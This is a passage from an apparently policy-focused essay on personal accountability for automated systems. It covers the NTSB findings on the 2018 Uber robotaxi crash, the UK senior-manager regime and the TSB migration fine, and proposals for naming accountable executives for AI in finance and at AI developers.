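| 5.6 seconds | Detects Herzberg, but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 1.2 seconds | Determines that a collision is imminent, but holds off braking for a second | Still looking down |
| About 1 second | Still holding off | Looks up |
| 0.02 seconds | Travelling at about 39 mph | Starts to steer left |

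The car sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact, according to The Parliament Magazine, which was far too late for anyone to use.

#### What the investigators found

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. Records showed that the phone was streaming a television show. She had a valid licence and had completed Uber's training, and the investigators found no evidence that she was tired. They concluded that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe if she had been paying attention.

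They also found that Uber had made the crash more likely in several ways:

- Its software kept changing its mind about what Herzberg was. With each change, it treated her as a new object and ignored where she had come from, so it could not predict her path. It had no way to anticipate that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk, although Uber's operators sometimes saw people do so.
- When the system detected an emergency that needed hard braking, it waited one second in case of a false alarm. If the crash was then unavoidable, it was designed not to brake hard just to reduce the impact.
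- Uber had switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking to avoid possible interference with its equipment. Volvo's simulations suggested that these might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.
- Uber had previously put two operators in each car but had cut this to one. It could review recordings of how they behaved, but it rarely did.

The NTSB found that Uber contributed to the crash by assessing risk poorly, overseeing its operators weakly and failing to deal with their loss of vigilance. It also criticised Arizona for not properly overseeing the tests, and found that Herzberg's unsafe crossing, possibly affected by drugs, had contributed. The NTSB's chairman called the crash "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber, according to Insurance Journal (2019). TTNews' *NTSB Slams Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture* reported that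 he described the failures of both the car and the operator as symptoms of the company's ineffective safety culture.

The NTSB does not decide legal liability. In the criminal case, the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Prosecutors did not charge Uber.

#### Was she a moral crumple zone?

The operator had much more control than the workers at Three Mile Island. She had a clear road ahead, a brake pedal and enough time to use it, and she knew that watching the road was her job. It was reasonable to hold her responsible for looking at her phone.

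Uber nevertheless controlled most of what made her distraction so dangerous. It decided that she would work alone, that almost nobody would check the recordings, and that the car would not use Volvo's emergency brakes. People predictably lose vigilance on long, uneventful drives, and Uber's test cars had already driven that route about 50,000 times. A company that relies on a person's attention has to plan for lapses. By that standard, she was a moral crumple zone in one respect, because she alone was held criminally responsible although she deserved only some of the blame.

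The Uber crash is good evidence that a legal duty to watch does not keep someone watching. Uber later put a second operator in its cars, monitored operators' attention in real time and made Volvo's emergency braking available during tests. These changes made the system less dependent on one person's concentration, which the operator's conviction five years after the crash did not do.

Crashes that safety drivers prevent by braking do not produce accident reports, so the case does not show that safety drivers never work. The prosecutors' decision also does not show that Uber was blameless, because a company can contribute to a death without committing a crime that prosecutors think they can prove. Since the driver pleaded guilty, no jury heard her case or weighed her failure against Uber's.

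The case also has little bearing on remote supervisors, who usually become involved only after a vehicle has stopped. It is more relevant to London's supervised robotaxis, whose safety drivers have almost the same job as the operator in Tempe. Before blaming one of these drivers for a crash, a court should ask how long he had been driving, whether the company monitored his attention and what it did when his attention slipped.

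### When it is fair to name an overseer

Naming an overseer is defensible if the following conditions hold:

1. She can see the errors she is supposed to catch, before they do harm.
2. She has enough time to understand the situation, even when several systems need her at once.
3. She can stop or overrule the system without asking permission, and her employer does not punish her for stopping it in good faith.
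4. Her employer has tested whether she catches errors under her normal workload, and has fixed the problems it found.
5. She answers only for her own duties. The company answers for the design of the system, the number of cases or vehicles it gives her, and errors she could not have noticed.
6. She knows what she may be liable for and has agreed to take the role.

Germany's technical supervisor could meet these conditions when approving a manoeuvre for a stopped bus, but not when a moving bus makes an error it hasn't detected.

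The recruitment manager with 24 seconds per application fails the second condition. She probably fails the first too, because a bias against women that would be clear in the figures for 600 applicants may be invisible in any single ranking. Her employer could fix both problems by giving her those figures, more time and the authority to suspend the tool. Until then, the employer should not be able to use her signature as evidence that a human was in control.

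Employers are most likely to skip the fourth condition, because a test could show that their safeguard doesn't work. Regulators should therefore demand the test results before they give a company any credit for having an overseer. A new system will have little test data, so the company should start the overseer on a few cases and add more only as the evidence improves.

For some systems, no overseer could have enough control to answer for the outcome, perhaps because the decisions come too fast or the errors are too hard to see. A law should then instead name someone who decides whether to use the system and how many people supervise it. In the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, that would have been the manager who took the second operator out of the car.

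## Has making senior bankers personally accountable changed how British finance is run?

Personal accountability has changed how senior people in British finance divide and record their work, and it has probably made many of them more careful. There is much less evidence that it has prevented failures. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR), which began with banks in March 2016, a firm must name the person responsible for each main part of its business. Regulators can penalise that person for not taking reasonable steps to prevent a breach, but they seldom have. One of the few they penalised was Carlos Abarca, technology chief of the high-street bank TSB. In 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system built by a supplier, and the system failed when it went live.

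### Why Parliament wanted names

British taxpayers bailed out several banks in the 2008 financial crisis. Business Recorder's *Bankers jostle to be junior as UK accountability rules kick in* describes public anger that so few senior bankers were punished for the crisis or for later scandals, such as the rigging of the Libor interest rate.

The system at the time, the Approved Persons Regime, required regulators to vet people before they took important jobs. In a House of Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Banking* (2013), Lord Turnbull said that it controlled entry to senior posts but did not influence how people behaved once they held them. He said it sometimes failed to control entry too, and gave the example of the Reverend Paul Flowers, who had chaired the Co-operative Bank.

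The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards reported in 2013 that senior bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The Commission said that these bankers, knowing that ignorance would protect them from punishment, "promptly donned the blindfolds" (quoted in New Statesman, *Five questions answered*, 2013). According to the FCA's *PCBS response*, there was often little realistic prospect of enforcement against senior individuals.

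Matthias worried about operators who could not control their machines, whereas the bankers could control their banks but had good reason not to look too closely. The Commission wanted each important responsibility to belong to one person, because "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". The Bank of England's *BoE response to Final Report of Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards* accepted that senior people in large firms have to delegate tasks, but not that delegating should dilute their responsibility.

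Parliament also made it a separate crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison, to make a management decision that causes a bank to fail. City A.M.'s *Jail bankers for failure?* (2016) called the offence an "unworkable paper tiger".

### How the regime works

Two regulators run the regime. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, checks that banks and insurers are sound. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat customers and behave in markets. They introduced the regime in three phases.

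| Date | Who came under the regime |
|---|---|
| March 2016 | Banks, building societies, credit unions and the largest investment firms |
| December 2018 | Insurers, which already had a similar scheme for their senior staff |
| December 2019 | Most other financial firms, such as asset managers and financial advisers |

A bank's head of operations, who is responsible for its technology, holds what the rules call a senior management function. So do the chief executive, the finance chief and the people who chair the board and its main committees. The bank must satisfy itself that each of them is fit for the job and then get a regulator's approval. The Prudential Regulation Authority's (PRA's) *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) reports 1,360 applications, 1,146 approvals and 98 withdrawals by firms in the year to September 2020. The PRA had never formally rejected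 anyone, perhaps because firms withdrew candidates who were likely to fail.

The bank writes a statement of responsibilities for each senior manager, setting out what they answer for. It must also divide certain prescribed responsibilities, such as outsourcing and whistleblowing, among its senior managers. A responsibilities map shows how the whole bank is managed. If a payment system fails, the regulator can look up who was in charge of it. Investigators often could not establish this after 2008.

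Conduct rules require nearly everyone at a bank to act with integrity, take due care and be open with regulators. A senior manager must also take reasonable steps to control her part of the business and make sure that it follows the rules. She may delegate, but must take reasonable steps when she does.

Some staff below senior managers could still do serious harm, such as traders who take large risks. Regulators do not approve them, but the bank must certify every year that they are fit for their jobs. When a bank hires a senior manager or certified staff, it must get references covering the previous six years, so that someone with a bad record cannot move to another firm without the new employer finding out. Separate pay rules allow banks to withhold or take back bonuses.

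The old regime required approval for about 14,800 people at the firms the PRA regulates. In 2020 those firms had about 7,850 senior management functions, so the PRA could examine fewer people more closely.

### What the regulator has to prove

The Commission originally wanted to reverse the burden of proof, so that if a bank broke the rules, the senior manager in charge of that area would be liable unless she proved that she had taken reasonable steps to prevent it. She would know best what she had done. But CMS Law-Now's *Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards Final Report* (2013) questioned whether this was compatible with the presumption of innocence, particularly if prosecutors also brought criminal charges.

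The government dropped the reversal before the regime began, while preparing to extend it to the rest of the industry. A presumption designed for the heads of large banks would have been hard to justify for someone running a three-person advice firm. A lawyer quoted in Financial Reporter's *'Reckless' senior bankers face jail under new law* welcomed the change, although he thought the old regime had not been fit for purpose.

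Parliament replaced the presumption with a "duty of responsibility". To penalise a manager under it, the regulator must prove that:

1. the firm broke a regulatory requirement;
2. the manager was responsible for the activity in which the breach happened;
3. the manager did not take the steps that someone in that post could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach or stop it continuing.

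The statement of responsibilities should usually settle the second point, so most arguments will be about the third. The FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime Banking Stocktake Report* does not give a complete list of reasonable steps. Such a list would be convenient for managers, but a manager who had ticked every item could then ignore an obvious problem missing from it.

Britain has since been harsher on people in the car industry. If a self-driving car company misleads the government about safety, its nominated individual can avoid a criminal conviction only by proving that she was diligent. A senior banker faces only a fine, and the regulator has to prove its case. If reversing the burden of proof was too harsh for senior bankers, who have large salaries and real power, it is hard to justify for an engineer who may not have either.

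### TSB's computer migration

TSB separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept renting Lloyds' computer system, which it could have used until 2024. In March 2015 the Spanish bank Sabadell bid to take over TSB, partly because it expected to save money by moving TSB to Sabadell's system, Proteo, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023). Sabadell wanted to finish the move by the end of 2017.

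Carlos Abarca was then in charge of processes and information at Sabadell and chief executive of SABIS, its computer services company. He began designing the move in July 2015. In October TSB hired him as its chief information officer and put him in joint charge of the project. TSB then appointed SABIS to build, test and run a British version of Proteo, so Abarca had to supervise a company he had just been running.

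SABIS was to provide the services of 85 subcontractors, 11 of which performed critical or important functions. TSB had no contracts with them and depended on SABIS to check their work.

#### The warnings

TSB planned to switch systems on 5 November 2017. When the work fell behind, Abarca played a key part in postponing the switch. But TSB publicly announced a new target of early 2018 almost a month before its board approved a new plan. Work under that plan soon fell behind too. In January 2018 the bank's risk team warned that switching in April would depart from three of the principles TSB had adopted to keep the move safe.

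The bank had already moved a few services early, including cash machines, fast payments and the mobile app, and had problems with each. A report that Abarca helped produce in October 2017 found that testing had missed defects and that recovery from failures was slow. The same month, a report to the board raised the concern that TSB still did not understand the risks in the service SABIS would run, including those from subcontractors. SABIS acknowledged that TSB might not be able to see those risks well enough. But TSB never formally reassessed whether SABIS could do the job.

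| April 2018 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4 | SABIS asks its four most critical subcontractors to confirm that they are ready |
| 5 | SABIS tells Abarca that three have confirmed, that some tests are unfinished and that it expects no problems |
| 10 | The fourth subcontractor confirms, and the board meets to decide whether to give up its fallback, a copy of the Lloyds system |
| 17 | SABIS finishes the remaining tests, and Abarca signs a statement that SABIS is ready |
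| 18 | The board receives a 972-page memo recommending the switch |
| 20–22 | TSB moves its customers to the new system over a weekend |

Nearly all the assurances from SABIS and its subcontractors came with a list of unfinished tasks or tests. Abarca did not ask for updated assurances, or check whether SABIS had questioned what the subcontractors told it. His statement to the board covered SABIS in one paragraph, which ended, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The board never received the letter from SABIS.

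#### The failure

The data moved successfully, but the new system did not work properly. Customers had trouble reaching their accounts online, by phone and through the app, and all 550 branches had problems. TSB could not realistically go back to the Lloyds system. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB did not fully resolve it until 10 December.

TSB paid customers £32.7 million in redress, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB’s ex-information head for IT failings*. In December 2022 the two regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. The PRA fined Abarca in April 2023, almost five years after the failure. It started with 15% of his annual income of about £777,000, or £116,600, and cut this by 30% because he had agreed to settle. He paid £81,620, between five and six weeks' income.

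#### What he could have done

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined Abarca for relying too heavily on what SABIS told him, not for failing to find the technical faults, which were mostly in the system's configuration, capacity and code. It did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless. He should have had SABIS reassessed after the early services went wrong, found out how it checked its subcontractors and made sure the unfinished work was completed. These steps would have cost far less than the damage. In the PRA's view, his conduct was outside "the range of reasonable responses" for someone in his post, a test that should leave managers some room for honest misjudgement.

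Holding Abarca accountable seems fair. He had months to act, whereas the Uber operator in Tempe had only seconds. He chaired the committee that delivered the migration, and he had already helped to delay it once. He therefore had the earlier opportunity to take precautions that Baum and colleagues look for, which is why he does not fit Elish's description of a moral crumple zone very well. Still, he was not the only person who could have stopped the migration. The bank's risk team and internal auditors gave the board their own opinions, consultants wrote more than 40 reports, and the board ultimately oversaw the project. Because Abarca settled, no tribunal tested the PRA's view of what he should have done.

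The regime made it easy to identify the responsible person afterwards, but it did not stop him from approving a system that wasn't ready. TSB had asked each of its top executives to sign a statement that their part of the bank was prepared. Apart from Abarca's extra paragraph on SABIS, the statements were identical, which suggests that signing had become a formality. The PRA found that TSB had relied too much on SABIS because both belonged to the same group. Abarca was a poor choice to correct that. A bank could make such statements more useful by requiring the executive to list unfinished tests and by getting a second signature from someone with no ties to the supplier.

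### The enforcement record

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) opened investigations into 26 individuals between January 2016 and late 2020. At the end of that period, 16 investigations were still open and one more case was waiting for a tribunal, so at least nine had ended. The PRA does not break down how they ended, and most of the completed cases concerned breaches of older rules. These figures exclude investigations by the Financial Conduct Authority.

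The best-known early penalty was on Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays. In 2018 the two regulators fined him about £642,000 in total for trying to find out who had written an anonymous whistleblowing letter. His case showed that the regulators would penalise the head of a large bank. But he was fined for his own actions, so his case is much less useful than Abarca's for judging how far a manager must go to control other people's work.

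Firms must also tell regulators when they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules, including by cutting their pay. In about four and a half years, the PRA received 16 such reports about senior managers and 104 about certified staff, a number it called modest. Between 2014 and 2018, banks and insurers had reported nearly 400 serious events that led them to cut someone's bonus. Some of those events came before the regime, and others may not have involved a breach. Even so, the gap suggests that some firms were punishing people without telling the regulator why.

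### Have managers behaved better?

In the PRA's 2020 evaluation, 94% of the senior managers and 96% of the firms that responded said the regime had changed behaviour in the industry for the better. Some firms gave examples, such as better handovers between senior staff and clearer responsibilities for the board.

These survey answers are weak evidence, since a bank has little to gain by telling its regulator that the rules have failed. The PRA itself warned against reading too much into them. Reid notes in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the survey covered less than 10% of about 1,500 firms. The people Reid interviewed insisted on anonymity because compliance was a sensitive subject, which is another reason to doubt the favourable figures.

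A survey by UK Finance, the banks' trade association, found greater caution about risk among 60 senior managers at 25 banks. Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks* reports less evidence of change among other staff. The survey, too, relied on what managers said about themselves.

The share of bank employees who agreed that their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019 in surveys by the independent Banking Standards Board. This is encouraging, because employees have less reason to flatter their bosses than the bosses themselves do. But more firms joined the survey over those years, so part of the rise may reflect a change in who answered.

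Academic research on the British regime has relied mainly on interviews and legal analysis. Hickman's *Reforming Bank Culture* (2023) concluded that the regime is fit for purpose in principle but falls short in practice. In interviews described in an Oxford Law Blogs post (2024), participants reported more conscientious decisions and better records, but also more defensive behaviour.

Australia introduced a similar regime for banks. Sheedy and Canestrari‐Soh (2023), in *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?*, surveyed accountable executives and people who reported to them, and held 41 interviews in 15 organisations. They found that the regime made executives feel more accountable and that this encouraged more diligent thinking. Sheedy had earlier reported from the same project that people formally registered as accountable felt this most strongly. But registered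 people hold the top jobs and might well have felt more accountable than their staff anyway.

None of this research compares similar firms with and without the regime, although its staggered introduction provided a good opportunity to do so. Banks came under the SM&CR in March 2016 and asset managers only in December 2019. A researcher could compare how often each group broke the rules, cut bonuses or had serious computer failures in the years between. Insurers would be a less useful comparison because they had a similar scheme in the meantime. Banks and asset managers face different risks, so the result would not be conclusive, but it would be much better evidence than asking managers whether they have improved.

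### Few cases: deterrence or weak enforcement?

The small number of penalties may mean that managers take more care because they fear investigation, which leaves few cases to bring. The PRA also says it uses the regime mainly in everyday supervision. When it writes to a bank about a serious risk, it increasingly asks which senior manager will fix it. A manager who then fixes the problem does not appear in any enforcement figures. About 70% of PRA supervisors said in 2019 that the regime had helped them hold individuals to account.

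The Transparency Task Force, a campaign group, argued in its *TTF response to HM Treasury consultation on SMCR* (2023) that the regulators have enough powers but are reluctant to use them, and that nobody holds the regulators to account for this. In *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime in UK practice and global context*, Hickman and Brener, who interviewed people involved in running the regime or subject to it, treat the lack of enforcement as a problem mainly because of the signal it sends.

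Deterrence probably explains part of the low number, but it cannot explain why it took almost five years to fine Abarca, whose responsibilities were in writing and who agreed to settle. A manager who expects a penalty of a few weeks' income, years later, has less to fear than the regime's designers intended. The damage to her reputation may worry her more.

The regulators could make it much easier to tell which reading is right by publishing a short explanation, without naming anyone, whenever they fine a firm but none of its managers. The low number of fines for managers would look like a success if the regulators had usually found that the manager took reasonable steps, but not if they had usually lacked the staff or evidence to investigate.

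### Cost, delay and caution

Firms complain that the regime is slow and expensive. Regulators have had up to three months to decide on a senior appointment. Large firms assess thousands of staff a year to renew their certificates, and several told the Treasury that the certificate had become a formality. Some said that personal accountability puts off foreign candidates, particularly Americans. When the regime began, lawyers and compliance experts told Business Recorder that some bankers were playing down their importance to avoid being named.

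Defensive behaviour is harder to judge because some caution is useful. Some of the managers described on the Oxford Law Blogs felt compelled to "lawyer up" or avoid risk. A manager who refuses to launch a computer system until she has seen the test results is also avoiding risk, and that caution would have helped TSB's customers. Caution is wasteful when it produces records that protect the manager without improving the decision. In Australia, Sheedy's early findings did not link greater accountability with excessive stress at work.

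In July 2025 the government proposed to cut the regime's burden on firms by half. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) sets out the changes it decided on in April 2026, most of which need an act of Parliament:

| Now | Planned |
|---|---|
| Annual certification is a legal requirement | Regulators can write more flexible rules |
| Regulators approve every senior manager in advance | Firms can appoint some senior managers and notify the regulators |
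| Statute sets detailed rules for statements of responsibilities | Regulators decide what the statements must contain |
| Firms must by law report disciplinary action for conduct breaches | Regulators decide what firms must report |
| Regulators have three months to decide on an application | They will have two months, which they already aim for |

The FCA and the PRA published their first set of rule changes on 22 April 2026 and plan to consult on more once the legislation is before Parliament.

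Most of the 58 responses to the consultation supported the changes, which is unsurprising because nearly all the organisations the Treasury lists are financial firms, trade associations or professional bodies. A minority warned that standards could vary between firms, and that a parent group might press a firm to appoint an unsuitable person. That worry is realistic, because TSB hired Abarca from the group that was taking it over. But the regulators' approval process did not prevent his appointment, which weakens the case for approving every manager in advance.

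Ending annual certificates seems sensible if they have become a formality. The statements of responsibilities deserve more protection, because the PRA used Abarca's to show what he was responsible for. Without it, he could have argued that SABIS was somebody else's concern. Firms reasonably object to updating a statement whenever a manager goes on leave, and some suggested recording minor changes internally instead. The regulators should accept this only if those records show who was in charge of each activity on any given date, because investigators may not ask until years later.

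## Could a senior-manager regime be applied to AI?

Britain already applies its senior-manager regime to AI inside financial firms. An executive who answers for a bank's lending also answers for its lending software, even if the bank bought it from a supplier. Extending the regime to the companies that develop AI would be much harder, because no British regulator licenses or inspects them. A narrower version, which would make executives at these companies responsible only for the accuracy of what their company tells the authorities, could work sooner.

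### No senior manager for AI

In an October 2023 feedback statement, the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA reported that most respondents thought the existing senior management functions could cover AI. The regulators have not added a new one. David Geale, an executive director of the FCA, defended this position to MPs in October 2025, saying that "somebody is on the hook through the senior managers regime" when a firm uses AI (Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). That person could be the chief executive, the chief risk officer or the head of the business unit, depending on where the firm uses AI.

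This is sensible because a separate AI chief would give other executives an excuse to avoid responsibility. If a bank's lending software discriminated, the head of lending could say the software was the AI chief's job. But if a bank used one model to assess loans, detect fraud and draft replies to complaints, three executives could each assume that another had checked it. The PRA's 2023 principles on managing model risk partly address this by asking the banks they cover to make a senior manager responsible for the overall framework. The principles apply to any technology but deliberately include points relevant to AI, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026).

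Accountable executives often don't fully understand the AI they are using. Tom Mutton of the Bank of England told the MPs that only 34% of managements in a survey felt they fully understood their models. He later gave 34% as the share without a full understanding, but his first statement fits better with his colleague Jonathan Hall's evidence that 46% had only a partial understanding.

### What MPs asked for and what the FCA published

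In *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published on 20 January, the Treasury Committee asked the FCA for guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and how much assurance senior managers need before they rely on it. The Committee also accused the authorities of taking a "wait and see" approach. *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (Wiles, 2026) reports that the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA all rejected that description.

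The FCA agreed in March to publish examples of good and poor practice. The Mills Review, which the FCA had commissioned on AI in retail finance, reported in July while the FCA was still collecting those examples. It described five levels of autonomy, from software that helps when asked to software that carries out approved actions while a person monitors it. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026) explained that the senior managers regime would stay the same, though the law firm expected the FCA to clarify how the regime applies to autonomous AI.

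The FCA published the examples on 19 October as *AI in financial services* (2026). The document contains 20 short case studies and creates no new requirements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). In some of the firms the FCA looked at, staff had started using AI tools before anyone had decided who was in charge of them. When problems appeared, nobody knew whom to tell, and adding governance later left gaps in accountability.

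The FCA's examples of good practice for senior managers include taking reasonable steps to understand and reduce the AI risks in their own areas, and getting expert help when needed (National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*). A firm should also be able to explain who oversees a model day to day and who is ultimately accountable for its use, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026).

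The FCA met the deadline, but it did not answer the Committee's harder question. Telling managers to take reasonable steps to understand a risk mostly repeats a duty they already had. In November, Rundle (2026, *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*) complained that the publication explained little about what the regulator expects. Managers cannot look to past cases for an answer either. At the October 2025 hearing, Geale could not recall the FCA ever telling a firm that its management was not on top of its AI. A year later, 86% of financial firms were using AI, according to *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (The Paypers, 2026).

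### When the supplier changes the model every week

A bank can test an ordinary machine once and expect it to work the same way next month. But if a supplier updates an AI model every week, the bank uses 52 versions a year and can learn little about the thirtieth by testing the first. Mutton told the MPs that knowing when a model has changed is the key thing and one of the most difficult parts.

The model may also be impossible to explain fully, but Geale said that "I did not understand it" is no defence. He said the FCA had already taken enforcement action against a high-cost lender that did not adequately understand its algorithm, although that case did not necessarily involve AI.

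Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, offered a way to reconcile these positions. He accepted that nobody fully understands these models, but argued that how much a firm needs to understand depends on what could go wrong. An AI research assistant requires much less understanding than an AI that trades. A firm can also limit the danger without a full explanation of the model, by testing it for unexpected behaviour, comparing it with a simpler version of itself and fitting a kill switch.

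One of the MPs, Chris Coghlan, found this familiar because in 2007 he had audited a big investment bank's models of complex mortgage debt and, he admitted, "didn't have a clue" what was in them. Hall replied that the banks which lost the most had overlooked how much depended on the assumption that borrowers in different parts of America would not all get into trouble at once. Even a senior manager who can't follow the mathematics should find out which assumption would do the most damage if it were wrong, and have somebody watch it.

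A bank keeps this responsibility even when it buys the model from a supplier. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) says the FCA's consistent message is that firms cannot outsource responsibility to algorithms or vendors. But the FCA has also called it a "challenge" for firms to work out whether a supplier's use of AI fits their own risk rules, according to MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance*.

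The nearest precedent is the fine on TSB's Carlos Abarca, who relied on a supplier's assurances without checking them. He had months to ask questions, but a manager whose supplier updates its model every week may have a few days or none. She therefore has to take most of her reasonable steps earlier, when she agrees the contract. She can insist on notice of every change, the right to keep using the old version for a while, and a way to switch the model off without closing the business.

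A small lender may lack the bargaining power to get those terms from a large technology company, but it could still refuse to use the model for important decisions. The government could help by designating big AI and cloud companies as "critical third parties", which would let financial regulators oversee the services they provide to the sector. The Committee wanted this done by the end of 2026. The Treasury replied in April that it was gathering evidence and expected to make its first decisions that year.

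### A lender that refuses the wrong people

Suppose a bank receives 10,000 loan applications a week, 1,000 of them from self-employed people. A supplier's model approves 70% of the self-employed and 75% of everyone else. Then an update makes the model treat irregular income as a sign of financial trouble. Approvals for the self-employed fall to 40%, so the bank refuses 300 more of them every week.

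The head of lending, who is the responsible senior manager, gets a weekly report showing that the overall approval rate has fallen from 74.5% to 71.5%, which could easily happen in an ordinary bad week. It also shows how many borrowers are missing payments, but the manager cannot detect the mistake from that figure, because the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Geale told the MPs that the FCA can look at complaints, but few of these applicants will complain, since they don't know the model has changed. After eight weeks the bank has wrongly turned away about 2,400 people.

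The FCA could penalise the head of lending under the duty of responsibility, but only if it showed that the bank itself had broken a rule. That could be difficult, because a bank may turn down a good customer by mistake without breaking any rule. The FCA would probably argue that the bank had inadequate controls or had breached the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. It could instead accuse her of breaking the conduct rule on controlling her own part of the business, which does not require a breach by the bank. Either way, the main dispute would be whether she took reasonable steps.

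| What she had done | How good her defence would probably be |
|---|---|
| Accepted the supplier's word that each update was safe | Poor, since Abarca made much the same mistake |
| Tested the first version thoroughly, but none of the updates | Poor, if she knew that the model changed every week |
| Tested every version and compared approval rates for the main groups of applicants, but missed a fault in a very small group | Good |
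| Negotiated a right to notice, which the supplier broke by changing the model secretly | Good for the first few days, and weaker each week that her own figures showed a problem |

She could have caught this error without knowing how the model works. The bank has records of past borrowers who repaid their loans, including self-employed ones, and could run 2,000 of their applications through each new version before using it. If the update suddenly refused hundreds of people who had repaid, the bank would stay on the old version and call the supplier.

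This test can miss wrongful refusals, because the bank has repayment records only for people it accepted. If every version of the model had wrongly refused a certain kind of applicant, the records would include few of them. The bank could learn more by lending small amounts to a random sample of people the model had narrowly refused and seeing who repaid. Some of these loans would go bad, so it is reasonable to expect this of a large bank but probably not of a small credit union.

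The FCA should make steps like these the minimum for important decisions such as credit: test every version, compare results between groups, and keep the ability to return to an earlier version. It should also make clear that a manager needs a very good reason to skip the minimum, and that meeting it does not excuse her from acting on other warnings.

The growth of autonomous AI will make even this harder. The Paypers reports that the FCA wants continuous assurance for AI agents and plans a framework covering their identity, the authority people delegate to them and who is accountable. A weekly report would come too late to stop an agent from wrongly moving a customer's savings. The head of savings could still set limits in advance, such as a maximum transfer, and answer for whether those limits were sensible.

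### Naming people at AI companies

The head of lending can reject a faulty model, but only the supplier's staff can repair it, and the regime does not cover them. Several politicians and officials have proposed designating an accountable person at the supplier as well.

In Britain, Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced an Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in 2023 and again in 2025. It would have ministers require every business that develops, deploys or uses AI to designate an AI officer, who would have to ensure that the business used AI safely, ethically and without bias. The requirement is too broad, since a café that uses a chatbot to answer emails would apparently need an officer. It also gives one person responsibility for everything, which the financial regulators sensibly avoided. An AI officer who reports to the head of products may lack the authority to stop a product.

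In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering a much smaller group, the developers of the most expensive AI models. Each developer would have had to designate senior personnel to ensure that staff followed its safety protocol. The chief technology officer or someone more senior would also have had to sign an annual statement of compliance. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

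The most detailed plan is in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to divide responsibility for severe risks among several people. An executive such as the head of research or product owns the risks that their work creates. Another executive, such as the chief risk officer, supports and monitors that work and must not run the business that creates the risks. A board committee may oversee both executives, and someone such as the head of internal audit checks whether this arrangement works.

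This is close to a bank's responsibilities map. It would also have been useful at TSB, where Abarca supervised a company he had recently run. But the code is voluntary, and although it makes companies allocate the work, it doesn't expose any of these executives to a personal fine.

### What exists already

Several governments have already named people for parts of this job, though mostly with much weaker consequences than in British finance.

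| Scheme | Who is named | For what | At what personal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's Online Safety Act | A senior manager, if the regulator asks | The company's answers to the regulator | Up to two years in prison |
| Australian government policy | An accountable official in each agency | Carrying out the AI policy | Ordinary workplace discipline |
| Singapore's framework for AI agents | People the organisation chooses | Setting limits, approving actions, monitoring | None under the framework |
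| White House accord | No individual, but a board committee and an outside auditor | Internal controls | None under the accord |

#### The Online Safety Act

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 has the harshest penalties. When Ofcom, the communications regulator, demands information from an online service, it can require the company to name a senior manager who could reasonably be expected to ensure a proper answer. If the company then commits an offence, such as giving Ofcom false information, the named manager is also guilty of an offence if she failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent it.

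This rule is better than the one for the nominated individual at a self-driving car company because it requires someone in a position to get the answer right.

The Act goes further for some duties to protect children. If Ofcom confirms that a company has broken one of these duties and orders it to fix the breach, failing to comply can be a crime. Directors and managers can be guilty too if they agreed to the failure, knowingly allowed it or caused it by neglect. They get a clear warning before they risk prison, and nobody has to guess which steps would have been reasonable. A law on AI developers could copy this approach.

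The Online Safety Act may soon apply directly to more AI companies. The government has announced that it will bring AI chatbots within the Act's scope, which the FCA welcomed in its reply to the Committee, according to Regulation Tomorrow.

#### Australia and Singapore

Since 2024, a national policy on AI has required the Australian government agencies it covers to designate accountable officials. These officials carry out the policy and report new high-risk uses to the Digital Transformation Agency, which runs the policy. A revised version from December 2025 added an owner for individual uses of AI. This was useful because an official accountable for the policy across a whole department may know very little about the software that checks pension claims. The scheme covers government users of AI but not the companies that develop it.

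Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a framework for AI agents in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit what an agent can do, decide which actions need a person's approval, and check that the people approving them are paying attention. It also recommends dividing responsibilities clearly between executives, product teams, users and outside suppliers. The framework would help a bank decide what its savings agent may do overnight, but it is voluntary, so organisations do not have to name an accountable person.

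#### American laws and promises

California passed a lighter law in 2025, the year after the veto. It requires the biggest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Penalties of up to $1 million per violation apply to the company, which does not have to name a responsible executive.

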